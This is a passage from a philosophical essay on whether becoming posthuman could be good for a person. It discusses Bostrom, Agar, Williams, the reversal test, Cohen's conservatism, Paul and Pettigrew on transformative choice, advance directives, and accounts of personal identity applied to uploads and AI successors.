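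Bostrom infers from this that the gains are unlikely to stop mattering exactly where human ability stops. That seems right, but each gain could still matter less than the one before. He writes that for many mental abilities, each further improvement appears to be worth more at higher levels, but he concedes in a footnote that it would be difficult to tell whether the returns rise, fall or stay level. A ninety-year-old's wish for another year is good evidence about the value of the ninety-first year, but much weaker evidence about the value of the nine-hundredth.

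He has another argument that doesn't rely on extrapolating, in which he imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and reasons that so large a country probably holds something valuable. Likewise, the range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than the range open to us, and it would be odd if ours already contained all the best ones. This gives some reason to think that very good posthuman lives are possible, but much less reason to think that they would be good for us, because the best of them may suit beings who are not much like us.

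Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, makes this point in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He distinguishes the value of an ability's results from the value that exercising it has in itself for the person who has it. As the ability grows, its results may keep improving, but for human beings the value of exercising it may rise for a while and then fall, as the activity becomes harder for them to identify with. A runner who takes ten minutes off her marathon has more of what she runs for. If surgeons gave her legs that covered the distance in fifteen minutes without fatigue, she would reach the finish sooner, as she could by car, but she would lose most of what made running a marathon worth doing.

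Bostrom had already answered a related worry, that posthumans would find human challenges trivial and human culture dull. He wrote that they could take on harder challenges, and that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. Agar can accept that posthumans would find plenty to do. In his earlier book *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that some experiences and ways of living are valuable to members of one species but not another. On this view, the harder challenges might be excellent for posthumans without giving a human any reason to become one.

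The disagreement is partly about whose standards should count. Bostrom points out that children cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and perhaps we are in the same position towards feelings that only posthumans could have. Children who never experience love do miss something, whatever they think of it at ten. But children will normally come to want love, whereas we will not normally come to want posthuman feelings.

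Agar's argument is most convincing about activities that are interesting because of human limits, such as sport, craft and chess. It is weaker about health, since freedom from arthritis would surely be worth as much at 150 as at 50. Even where he is right, a gain worth less than it seems may still be a gain. To show that radical enhancement could not be good for us, he would need to show that every form of it would take away more than it gave us, which is much harder.

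### The tedium of a very long life

Bernard Williams thought that life would lose its value if it went on long enough. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become indifferent to everything, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

Williams started from what he called categorical desires, which can give a person a reason to go on living because they do not depend on the assumption that the person will be alive. Examples are the wish to finish a symphony or to see one's children grow up. Many other desires do depend on that assumption. Someone who expects to be here next winter wants a warm coat, but would not stay alive for the sake of the coat. Williams then set two conditions that an endless life must meet for someone to reasonably hope for it. The person who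 lives it must be the one who hoped for it, and the life must be suitably related to the aims that made them want to go on.

Williams concluded that an endless life would be either unbearable or not what the person had wanted. If the person's character stays much the same, the experiences that can mean anything to someone of that character will eventually run out, as they did for Makropulos, and the categorical desires will die. If the character keeps changing, new interests may hold off the boredom, but it becomes doubtful whether the distant life still satisfies the aims the person began with.

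John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can may be worth doing only once. But good food, music, sex and prayer are repeatable, and people enjoy them as much as before if they wait long enough. A life with a sensible mixture of these need not become tedious. A follower of Williams may wonder whether an occasional good dinner is a reason to live or only a comfort to someone who has other reasons, though many old people seem content with fewer pleasures than these.

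Makropulos is also an unfortunate example. She never matures past 42, she has outlived the people she loved, and she is alone in her condition. Bostrom assumes a society of posthumans, so nobody would have to be alone, and he includes the capacity to enjoy life among the things to be enhanced. He agrees that the mind would have to keep growing to prevent a very long life from becoming static or repetitive. Elsewhere he wonders whether Beethoven or Goethe, if still alive, would have turned into rigid old grumps who talked only of their youthful achievements, or would have kept developing as artists.

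Continued growth may cure the boredom, but it raises Williams's other difficulty. If Beethoven had grown for another two centuries, he might have come to care about nothing that he cared about in 1820. That would be a problem with choosing a change that alters one's values, and people could face it without living very long. Williams's argument is a weaker objection to long life itself, because it concerns life without end, and a person with a posthuman health span could stop living when they had had enough. Williams himself held that death is normally an evil for someone who still has categorical desires, and nothing in his argument suggests that such desires end at eighty, or at 170.

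### The reversal test

People who oppose longer lives may have a good reason, or they may favour whatever they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to help tell the difference. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are, and they cite much evidence for it. In one study, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one. Different needs are very unlikely to explain such a large difference between the groups.

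Bostrom and Ord develop their test mainly for intelligence, but they also apply it to lifespan. Suppose Anna thinks it would be bad if people stayed healthy for twenty years longer and then died. Someone applying the test asks her whether it would be good if people had twenty fewer healthy years. Like nearly everyone, she says this would be bad too. Her answers imply that the present healthy lifespan is a local optimum, meaning that a change in either direction makes things worse. Healthy life could have almost any length, and few lengths can be local optima. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one of them, so Anna needs to explain why it is.

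Anna could look for one in several places. Natural selection might have set our lifespan at the best length, as it has presumably set the size of our hearts in proportion to our bodies. But selection favours the spread of genes, in conditions very unlike ours, and does not tend to make lives as long as would be good for those who live them. Anna might instead object that longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers. Bostrom and Ord would reply that many such disruptions happen once, while the benefits last. She might appeal to risk, but longer lives could bring unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms. Or she might hold a person-affecting view, on which there is no reason to bring longer-lived people into existence, but this would not count against giving twenty more years to people who already exist.

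Anna may still have a better answer. Perhaps she fears that the old would never give up power. We can then fairly ask why she doesn't want shorter lives, since the old already hold a good deal of power. She could say that the harm is slight now and would grow steeply after another twenty years, while the loss from dying earlier would be large. If she can support that, she has met the challenge.

*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, came close to this point. After listing its worries about longer lives, the Council asked whether we might already have extended life too far and ought to undo some of the past century's gains. It said it would not favour doing so, but also did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it stopped there without explaining why shorter and longer lives would both be worse.

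They also have a double version of the test, which takes into account the drawbacks of making a change. Suppose something in the environment is about to shorten everyone's healthy life, and doctors can prevent this by permanently slowing ageing. Most people would want them to do so. Years later, the harmful factor is about to disappear, so people will now live longer than they did before the threat. If it would be absurd for them to take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespan back to what it was, there is a strong case that slowing ageing would have been good even without the threat.

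Bostrom and Ord's test shifts the burden of proof. It does not show that longer lives would be better, and people who defend the status quo can sometimes meet that burden. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit the present range of heights, and nobody would gain much from the change, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. People also pass the test if they think the trend has already gone too far. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to hold that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits, so he does not need to explain why the present amount would happen to be the best one.

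More importantly for the question of becoming posthuman, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive about very large changes. It would be surprising if the best lifespan were within a few years of the present one, but less surprising if it were somewhere between the present one and a thousand years. Anna could accept twenty extra years, and then another twenty, and still reasonably think that a thousand would be too many. The test also works only on something that can vary continuously, such as lifespan or intelligence. Whether AI should take humanity's place is not a question of degree, so asking "would you want the opposite?" has no clear meaning.

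### Keeping what already exists

Bostrom and Ord distinguish bias from attachment. In an experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. The students may have grown attached to what they had, which need not be irrational. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought something like this attachment is often right, and not only to one's own belongings. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it.

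A defender of Cohen can answer the reversal test without claiming that what exists happens to be the best possible. If an even finer college stood on the site of All Souls, Cohen's own college at Oxford, we would perhaps want to keep that one. We have reason to keep the present college because it is the one that exists, even if a better one is possible.

In a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013) sets out three grounds for the bias. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much value it has. We may value it because of its relation to us, as with a family house. And we may think that some things should be accepted as given rather than treated as ours to shape. Cohen gave most attention to the first of these, and he did not make the bias absolute. If a painting is worth 10 and the bias in its favour is worth 3, one should refuse to destroy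 it for a new painting worth 12, but not for one worth 14.

Bader argues that this way of stating the bias supports conflicting attitudes to the swap. Once the painting worth 12 exists, it is also a particular existing thing and deserves its own bonus of, say, 3. Looking back, the owner has lost 13 and gained 15. So the owner should dread the swap beforehand but be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra value.

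Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports another difficulty, raised by Samuel Scheffler. A painter may care about particular paintings rather than the total value of the world's art, and still destroy one of her own to make another. So valuing particular things isn't enough to make us prefer the ones that already exist. Quigley bases the preference on attachment instead. People become attached to what makes up their lives, breaking those attachments hurts, and someone who is always ready to replace what they have with something better will never be content. For example, a husband who kept looking for a slightly better wife would be missing much of the point of marriage.

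Other writers place more of the value in the thing itself. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that many of Cohen's cases have a simpler explanation, since an old building's history may be part of its value and a replacement would lack that history. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes instead that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, without needing a general bias towards the status quo.

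Applied to a person, Cohen's idea does not clearly count against enhancement. If the valuable thing is the person, giving her fifty more healthy years preserves her, and so does improving her memory, if she survives the change. On Jacob Nebel's version, as Quigley describes it, people matter for their own sake, and we have reason to preserve them if being preserved is good for them. If the valuable thing is instead her present character, the bias would count against a change that swept it away. It would also count a little against growing up, so parents who miss the five-year-old their teenager used to be are not making a mistake, though the gains of growing up are large enough to outweigh the loss. But if the change ended her life and put a better-off person in her place, hardly anyone would think it a fair exchange. We can explain this without Cohen's idea, because killing her would wrong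 her whether or not we have reason to preserve valuable things like colleges and paintings.

A species is a better test of Cohen's view because it could end without anyone being killed, as in the future where people stop having children and AIs succeed them. If humankind is a particular valuable thing, Cohen's bias gives a reason to regret its end even though the successors are better off. Its history would also be a reason for regret, since no replacement could have lived through it. On Quigley's account, the reason comes from people's attachment to humankind, which is widespread but would weaken as fewer people were left to feel it.

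It is hard to say how strong the reason would be. Sufficiently better successors would outweigh Cohen's bias, but nobody has said how much better they would have to be. Humankind has also changed continually, with every member replaced many times over, so it is unclear how much it could change and still be the thing we want to keep. Bader's difficulty also applies here. Once the AIs existed, they too would be particular valuable things, and they might be glad that they had replaced us. Their gladness would not show that the people before them had been wrong to resist, just as with the sixty-year-old who is glad to have grown up.

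### The cases the argument covers

Bostrom's argument applies most directly to enhancing a living person. It rests on a comparison with ordinary ageing, or at least its early part. The argument is strongest for a longer healthy life, because people near the present limit still want more and neither Agar nor Williams gives much reason to stop there. It is weaker for a radically different mind, because that case requires extrapolating furthest from what humans strive for, and the losses are hardest to foresee.

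Gradually replacing the brain would not in itself make anyone better off, because the new parts would do the same work as the old. It could be worth doing to stay alive, or as a step towards further improvements. The same is true of a scan-and-copy upload if the customer wakes up in the robot. If the customer dies instead, nobody has grown up, and the customer does not benefit from the robot's prospects, however good they are.

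The argument does not extend to an AI built from someone's records, one trained on human culture, or one that learned everything by itself. The valley story gives some reason to think that such minds could have very good lives. That is a reason to think the world might be better with them in it, but not that they would be good for us. Having a gifted child may be among the best things in a parent's life, but it isn't a way for the parent to grow up.

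## Choosing a change that alters what one values

Bostrom argues that some posthuman life would be good for a person now alive, but that person has to accept or refuse it while still human. By the time they find out what the new life is like, they may want different things from it. Philosophers who ask whether anyone can make such a choice sensibly have mostly written about becoming a parent, emigrating or becoming a vampire.

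### The vampire's offer

L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, describes a one-time offer to become a vampire. A single painless bite would permanently give a person new senses, great strength and a need to drink blood. The person's friends, who used to be much like them, have all accepted. They say that they would never go back, that life has a purpose it lacked before, and that they can't explain any of this to a human. Modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so there is little moral reason to refuse.

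Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned without going through it, and also changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Her real-life examples include having a first child, joining the military and emigrating.

People can learn what a new experience is like without changing what they value. Some people call durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. Someone who has never tried it doesn't know what it will taste like to them, but trying it will hardly alter what they care about. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the opposite case. Fernando's pension scheme lets him promise, irrevocably, to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He would like to do so, but he can imagine retirement well enough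 and knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

Perfect information would remove the first difficulty but not the second. If a human somehow learned exactly how every day as a vampire would feel, they would know they were going to relish the blood, but they would still have to decide whether to go by their present disgust or their future relish.

### What the converts can tell

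In standard decision theory, a person gives each outcome a value, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone who wants to choose by what vampire life would be like can't do this, because they don't know what value to give that life. Their problem goes beyond a gambler's uncertainty about which of the known prizes they will win.

Many philosophers think people know more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's point that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if the evidence is good enough, parenthood would not be a transformative experience for that person. This reply preserves her claim but limits it to people who have had no similar experience. Others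 compare an unfamiliar experience to the taste of a yellow grape, which someone who has eaten red and green grapes can sensibly guess.

The grape seems the right comparison for a longer healthy life, because an extra decade in good health would presumably resemble the last one. Bostrom's inference from what gifted people want works in much the same way. But if someone is considering a sense or emotion that no human has ever had, they have nothing similar to judge by.

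Another objection is that people can know that something is good without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though none can describe it, so it seems rational to look. Rachel McKinnon makes a related point about people considering a gender transition. If their present life is bad enough, they can have good reason to change it without knowing what the new life will be like. Similarly, a dying patient offered a posthuman body could prefer it to death without knowing much about it.

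Paul accepts that testimony is evidence people should take into account. But she argues that someone who relies on it alone is no longer choosing based on what the life would be like for them, and that a choice this personal should rest on values the chooser has assigned. This may describe well how people want to choose, but it does not show that trusting good advice is irrational. Nor do people usually seem inauthentic when they take a friend's word about a city before moving there.

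There are reasons to doubt the vampires' testimony that may not apply to the people around the mystery box. The vampires judge their lives by vampire preferences, which the human doesn't share. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, also wonders whether Dracula's kiss distorts its victims' desires, so that they would praise vampire life whatever it was like.

People who have already made such a change may also be the wrong people to ask. Sarah Moss argues that general statistics do not give someone knowledge of their own chances if they can't rule out belonging to an exceptional group. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. There are no posthumans yet, but the first people to become posthuman would probably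 be unusually keen on the idea, and a reluctant person might fare worse than they did.

According to Bykvist's review *Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul's own solution is that such a choice can be rational if the person values finding out what the experience is like, whether it turns out good or bad. This may suit a traveller choosing breakfast in Thailand, but it is less convincing when a bad result would be permanent. It also doesn't help someone choose between two transformations, because both would bring discoveries.

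### Whose values should count

Suppose a woman has somehow learned what a particular posthuman life would be like. By her present values, staying human scores 10 and becoming posthuman scores 4. By the values she would have later, the scores are 2 and 20.

| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Staying human | 10 | 2 |
| Becoming posthuman | 4 | 20 |

If only her present values count, she should stay human. But ignoring later values can lead to silly choices. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a high-speed theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today, so by his present tastes it looks like a bargain, but he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

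If only the woman's later values count, she should become posthuman. This view takes account of the person who will live that life, but it bases the whole decision on the values of someone who does not exist yet. She may reasonably ask why her present values should count for nothing.

Pettigrew argues that a person choosing such a change should count both their current values and the values they would have afterwards. He compares a person to a university, whose members change over the decades. A person's members are their past, present and future selves. The present self acts as chief executive and should choose on behalf of all of them, by taking a weighted average of the scores they give each outcome.

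Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to the woman's present values, so that 1 − *w* goes to her later ones. The averages are then:

- staying human: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
- becoming posthuman: 4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w*

Staying human scores higher only if 2 + 8*w* is greater than 20 − 16*w*, which means *w* must be more than 0.75. If her present values get exactly three-quarters of the weight, both options score 8.

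This calculation is right if her values will change whatever she does, as Fernando's will. If they would change only because she became posthuman, Pettigrew's method gives a lower threshold, because it scores each possible life only by the values of the selves who would live it. If she stays human, she never has posthuman values, so the 2 is left out and that life scores 10. Becoming posthuman still scores 20 − 16*w*, so staying human scores higher if *w* is more than 0.625.

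The result therefore depends on how she sets the weights, and Pettigrew gives her much freedom in setting them. She ought to give each self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. She may give less to a later self with whom she has little psychological connectedness (direct links such as shared memories, intentions and traits), but she doesn't have to. A woman who cannot recognise herself in the posthuman might keep 80 per cent of the weight for her present values and stay human. Her sister, with the same scores, might divide the weight equally and become posthuman. On Pettigrew's view, both could be choosing rationally.

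Long lives create a further difficulty. Pettigrew makes the weights add up to one, and he grants that this is a strong and perhaps implausible assumption when one possible life contains more selves than another. A posthuman life of nine hundred years would contain many more. If every year had equal weight, the woman's present values would hardly count.

### Comparing scores across selves

The averages also mean nothing unless a point on the woman's present scale is worth the same as a point on her later one. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by finding which gambles they would exchange for it. This gives the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes for that person, but it does not fix the size of the unit, so doubling all the scores would describe the same preferences equally well.

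Suppose we halve the posthuman's scores, from 2 and 20 to 1 and 10. This leaves the posthuman's preferences unchanged. But in the first version of the sum, the weight that present values must exceed for staying human to win falls from 0.75 to 0.6. Someone who gave them 0.7 would have to switch from becoming posthuman to staying human because of a change in notation.

Pettigrew tries to make the values of a person's different selves comparable by putting them on a common scale, matching the intervals between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul doubts that this works, drawing on evidence about how hard it is to compare the ways people with disabilities judge their own welfare. She also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as other people, when part of the puzzle is how to choose for a self one hopes to be.

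It is widely agreed that later preferences can count only if it makes sense to compare them with earlier ones. People do this roughly, as when a man of forty judges that sleep matters more to him than it did at twenty. The comparison is much harder with a posthuman whose emotions are stronger than any human's. If the posthuman rates its life higher than a human would, its life might be far better, or it might only be approving more strongly of an ordinary one.

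### Being glad afterwards

A simpler rule, which avoids this arithmetic, is that a change is good if the changed person endorses it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. A nudge is legitimate if the people it steered would afterwards judge themselves better off, provided they were well informed and thinking clearly.

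The test becomes problematic when a nudge changes what people value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines that he would rather stay childless and that the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad it happened. The nudge passes the test, although he had no wish to be a parent until it led him to adopt. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

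A more extreme case shows how little the rule requires. Suppose a procedure made people endorse whatever had just happened to them. A surgeon could use it after giving a patient fifty more healthy years, or after destroying the patient's ability to read, and the patient would be equally grateful. Under the rule, both operations were good for the patient. An experience theorist might agree that the second patient has gained something if they are now happier. But their endorsement is no evidence of whether they are better off without reading, because they would have given it anyway. The robot at Walker's kiosk gave weak evidence for a similar reason.

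Milder versions of this may be plausible. A discussion with Paul on the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) raises the same question about social media, which we could judge by the preferences people had before they became users or by those they have now.

The rule can fail even without manipulation. In Pettigrew's version of an example from Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not wait, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

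Pettigrew thinks this kind of reasoning makes the wrong comparison. Deborah compares how she would later feel about the child she has with how she would then feel about a child she never had. She should instead compare the love she would later feel for the child she has with how she would feel about the other child if she had waited, and she would love that child just as much. Likewise, the woman considering posthuman life should compare the 20 her posthuman self would give that life with the 10 she would still give her human life if she kept it, rather than with the 2 her posthuman self would give human life.

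Asking people both before and after the change is an improvement, but it isn't enough. Pettigrew describes someone who rates parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If they adopt, they will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer being a parent at both times, yet adopting would leave them with a life they value at 12, when staying childless would have given them one they valued at 120. Pettigrew's method takes a weighted average of present and future values. With three-quarters of the weight on present values, adopting averages 99 and staying childless 120, so the method correctly ranks staying childless higher.

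Pettigrew's method handles the surgeon case less well. Suppose the patient rated a life without reading at 4 and their present life at 10, and the procedure would make them rate the new life at 1,000. Even if their present values kept 99 per cent of the weight, the new life would average about 14, so the method would favour it. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a later self whose values are abhorrent, but liking one's life is not abhorrent. The method needs either a common scale that rules out such scores or a further condition on how the later values arose.

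### Growth and manufacture

One possible condition is that the earlier person could have understood the reasons for the new values. A student who gives up a political belief can often explain to her former allies what changed her mind. By contrast, a surgeon who operates on someone to make her prefer not to read has no argument to give her for that preference.

If this means grasping the reasons fully, it would rule out much ordinary growth, including Bostrom's example of coming to care about romantic love. Paul's examples also suggest that people learn some reasons only by living through the change. A looser version requires only that the earlier person can see roughly what kind of good the change would bring. A child who has friends can understand that much about love. Some posthuman goods, such as a deeper understanding of mathematics, would meet this looser requirement, but a good unlike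 anything in human life would not, however much posthumans might value it.

Approval after a change is also better evidence that the change was good if the person could have ended up disapproving. Paul notes that parenthood disappoints some people, which makes the testimony of happy parents more credible. The vampires all love their new lives, but the bite itself could cause that approval, whether or not the lives are good. The mystery box has the same weakness, since a box that delights everyone and a box that only makes everyone report delight would produce the same reports. Unanimous approval can still be well founded, as when nearly everyone cured of severe pain is glad of it. To tell whether it is, one has to find out how the change produces the approval.

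Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, concerns people who try to acquire a value they do not yet properly have. For example, someone who wants to appreciate wine cannot at first taste what they hope to enjoy. Callard thinks they can still act rationally, on what she calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons that point towards a good they can so far grasp only dimly and indirectly. She thinks even parenthood need not be a sudden leap, because people often spend a long time thinking and learning about it first.

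Aspiration differs from the surgeon's procedure because the aspirant does much of the work and can discover that they were mistaken. A novice may find after two years of tastings that wine isn't worth the trouble, but a patient whose surgeon installed a love of wine never had that chance. By this standard, a posthuman change that involved years of learning and opportunities to stop would look more like growth than one that happened overnight.

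But people can aspire to bad things. A recruit to a cult may start with a vague idea of perfect devotion and achieve it after years of work. Callard explains how it can be rational to pursue a value one does not yet understand. She would need a further argument to show that the value is worth reaching, or that the recruit's later contentment is evidence that it was.

### One step at a time

Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people could not make their biggest decisions rationally in the usual sense, but could make them reasonably by keeping the break with their old life small and leaving a way back. For example, a couple might live together before marrying. Bostrom similarly prefers slow change in freely chosen steps. Much ordinary change already happens this way. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually,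 as when a couple who first met for coffee end up married for forty years.

Small steps give people time to notice losses. They may need that time, since few of the students Molouki and colleagues followed had foreseen getting worse in any way. Yet a person can endorse every step and still end up where they would once have refused to go. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to be slightly less serious, and who thinks spending time with his witty friend Gail would help. Pettigrew's example ends there, but we can continue it.

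Suppose Giang's seriousness is 90 out of 100. He would like it to be 80 and would hate it to fall below 60. He sees more of Gail and reaches 80. If he still wants to be 10 points less serious than he is, he now wants to be at 70, and he finds friends more frivolous than Gail. Two steps later he is at 60, and then he goes to 50, by which time he thinks his old limit was stuffy. He approved of each step beforehand and was glad of it afterwards, but at the start he would have refused to go straight from 90 to 50.

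The steps mislead Giang because he consents to them one at a time and never judges the end result by the values he started with. He could do so if he kept a record of his original limit and looked at it before each step, or if he gave his past selves' values some weight, as Pettigrew recommends.

But his first self's refusal should not be final. Giang may have learned that jokes are more valuable than he thought, and many ten-year-olds would reject interests they later enjoy as adults. It matters whether he lowered his limit because he had discovered something or only because he was already close to the limit. In a long series of enhancements, it would be worth checking the reason for such changes every few steps, while it was still possible to turn back.

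### Binding a later self

Someone who fears such a drift might try to limit what their later self can do. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and expects to lose his ideals when he does. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. People do something similar when they sign an advance directive, which states the medical treatment they want or refuse if they can no longer decide for themselves.

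Dementia makes advance directives controversial. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her sandwiches and her painting, and liked holding a novel even if she could not follow it. Suppose that, years before, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now catches pneumonia.

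Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should respect the directive. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests" in what makes their life as a whole good. Margo still has pleasures, but she can no longer form or revise a view about her whole life, so he thought the view she held while competent should stand. For him, letting her shape how her life ends is part of respecting her autonomy.

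The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 article on Dworkin and dementia, arguing that doctors should give much more weight to the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life and no longer cares about the concerns behind the directive. People who sign directives may also know little about what living with dementia is like, and many do not think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end.

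Dresser's doubt about what signers know applies Paul's first difficulty to medicine, and it seems a good reason for caution. The doubt is weakest when the signer has nursed a parent through the disease. Such a person might object to a life like Margo's however pleasant it was, and then the dispute is about whose values should count. Pettigrew would give some weight to the values of both the younger and the later Margo. He also thinks a self may owe something to an earlier self whose sacrifices it benefits from, so the directive might count for more if the younger Margo had saved for her care. Neither consideration obviously justifies letting a contented woman die of a treatable illness.

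Some people would set the directive aside because they think the patient is no longer the person who signed it. Kevin Tobia's research suggests that such judgements depend on whether a change is for the better. He used versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod passed through his skull. According to the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, people were more inclined to say that Gage remained the same person if he had improved than if he had got worse, even when the change was equally large.

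Vilius Dranseika, a participant in the symposium's discussion, suspected that a decline may strike people as a bigger change than an improvement. His small pilot study was inconclusive because nearly everyone rated both changes as very large. If Tobia is right, though, a directive would seem least binding in the circumstances for which people usually write one, since dementia is a change for the worse.

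Commenting on Tobia's paper, Sarah Molouki pointed out that directives exist to let people make binding decisions for a later self who has fundamentally changed. If a directive lapses whenever the patient is "no longer themselves", it can never apply. This is a strong reason not to cancel a directive just because the patient no longer seems to be the same person. It does not show that the earlier self's wishes should always prevail, because following a directive exactly as its author intended can still mean treating the patient badly.

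A directive against posthuman values would raise a different problem. Someone might agree to an enhancement on condition that doctors reverse it if the patient stops caring about their children. Margo cannot reconsider what she signed, but the posthuman could read the directive, understand it better than the person who signed it, and explain why they now reject it. People usually let a competent adult overrule their younger self. Yet if the enhancement had worked like the surgeon's procedure, the posthuman would reject the directive just as firmly and perhaps argue just as well. To decide how far to trust the posthuman's views, the doctors would need to know how the change had produced them.

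## When a later mind is the same person, and whether that matters

Anyone who agrees to become posthuman in the hope of enjoying it, or who signs a directive about their own old age, assumes that the later individual will be them. Participants in Kevin Tobia's research seem to have judged whether someone was still the same person partly by whether the change was for the better. Philosophers have looked for a stricter test, but four leading accounts disagree sharply about cases where the brain is artificial.

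### Four accounts of survival

Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. On his account, a later being is the same individual as an earlier one if and only if it is the same organism, with the same continuing life processes, such as circulation and metabolism. Memory and character are irrelevant. On this view, a woman was once a foetus with no mind, and she would still exist if she fell into a permanent vegetative state.

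Jeff McMahan held in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that we are minds, and that a mind lasts only as long as the brain that sustains it. A later being is the same individual only if it has enough of the same brain, that part can still produce consciousness, and no one else has an equal share of the brain. On this account, the woman in the vegetative state has ceased to exist, although her organism is alive. But a patient with severe dementia who still sees and feels is the same individual, however little she remembers.

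Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit defined survival by the contents of the mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit required that an overlapping chain of strong psychological connectedness join the earlier person to the later one, that the chain have the right kind of cause, and that it not branch. He called connectedness strong if the number of direct psychological links from one day to the next is at least half the number that hold in the lives of nearly all actual people. Some supporters of this view accept only the normal cause, a continuing brain, but Parfit thought any cause would do. He compared an unusual cause to artificial eyes, which would be as good as real ones if they let people see just as well.

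Parfit's Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. It allows branching, so a person could stand in Relation R to two later people at once. That person could not be identical to both.

Marya Schechtman argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people become persons by understanding their experiences as parts of one continuing story. The story must roughly fit the facts, and they must be able to explain parts of it when asked. This account mainly concerns which actions and experiences belong to a person. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she turned to survival and argued that a person lasts as long as a single "person life", which has bodily, mental and social strands. A baby can have such a life because other people already treat it as a person.

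None of these philosophers judged all of the first six cases, so some entries in this table show what an account implies rather than what its defender wrote.

| Is the later mind the same person? | Same organism | Same conscious brain | Psychological continuity | One life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary ageing | Yes | Yes, while the brain can produce consciousness | Yes, while the chain holds | Yes |
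| 2. Enhancement | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless most links go at once | Yes, if the change fits into the life |
| 3. Gradual replacement | Probably, while the body lives | Doubtful | Yes, if artificial parts are an acceptable cause | Probably |
| 4. Scan-and-copy upload | No | No | Yes, if any cause will do and there is one upload | Possibly, if the upload takes up the person's life |
| 5. AI built from records | No | No | No | No |
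| 6. AI trained on human culture | No | No | No | No |

The accounts disagree even about edge cases of ordinary ageing. Walker imagines that a falling piano leaves someone in a permanent vegetative state, and that the relatives discuss turning off the machines. On Olson's account, they are deciding whether to end that person's life, but on McMahan's and Parfit's, the person has already ceased to exist.

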